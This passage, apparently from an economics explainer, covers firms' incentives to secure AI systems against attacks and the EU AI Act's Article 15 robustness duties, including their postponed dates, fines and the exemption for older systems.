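A firm should also deploy less AI than it would choose to. In Choi's example of a financial firm, with $e=1$ (again an illustrative value), the firm prefers to deploy 1.84 units, but the best amount for everyone is 0.53, with about twice as much defence per unit. If a regulator can limit deployment but can't make the firm improve its defence, the best limit is even lower, at 0.26. Rules that improve security therefore allow more use of AI than rules that only limit deployment.

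Spending on defence can also harm others by diverting attackers to them. Suppose an attacker expects to make $100,000 from one bank and $80,000 from another. If the first bank improves its security until an attack on it is worth only $50,000, the attacker moves to the second. The first bank has removed the whole threat to itself, but the attacker's expected gain has fallen by only $20,000. Bono argues that firms will therefore spend too much on protection that mainly diverts attackers, and too little on sharing what they know about attacks, which benefits everyone. Bono has not formally derived this result for many competing firms. A company may spend too much or too little overall, depending on whether its spending mostly stops attacks or mostly diverts them.

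### What a legal duty changes

A law can make a company count losses that it would otherwise ignore. The European Union's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and must resist attempts by outsiders to change how they behave. Where appropriate, security measures must address poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

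The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed it. The new date is December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems with sensitive uses, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is August 2, 2028. An ordinary spam filter is probably not a high-risk system in either category.

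According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a company that breaches the duties for high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. This changes the break-even calculation, because a company can be fined for weak protection even if nobody has attacked it. So the expected fine doesn't depend on $p$ or $c_a$, the two quantities that companies know least about.

Suppose a company with weak protection faces a 5% chance each year of a €15 million fine. Eliminating that risk is worth €750,000 a year. This is much less than the $3.6 million annual cost of robust training in the earlier example, but it would pay for a good deal of access control and red teaming. These may also be enough to comply, because Article 15 requires only solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", not a robust model. The law is therefore likely to increase general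 security spending more than spending on robust training.

A company can't easily tell what level of protection is appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions. Technical standards were supposed to fill in the details, but they are late, and the European Union gives this as one reason for the postponement. Until the standards exist, a cautious company may buy more protection than the law requires, and another may reasonably argue that it already has enough.

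Older systems are mostly exempt. If a lender puts a credit-scoring model into service before December 2027, the duty applies only once the lender significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption could discourage the lender from making an old model more robust, since the improvement might count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the Act.
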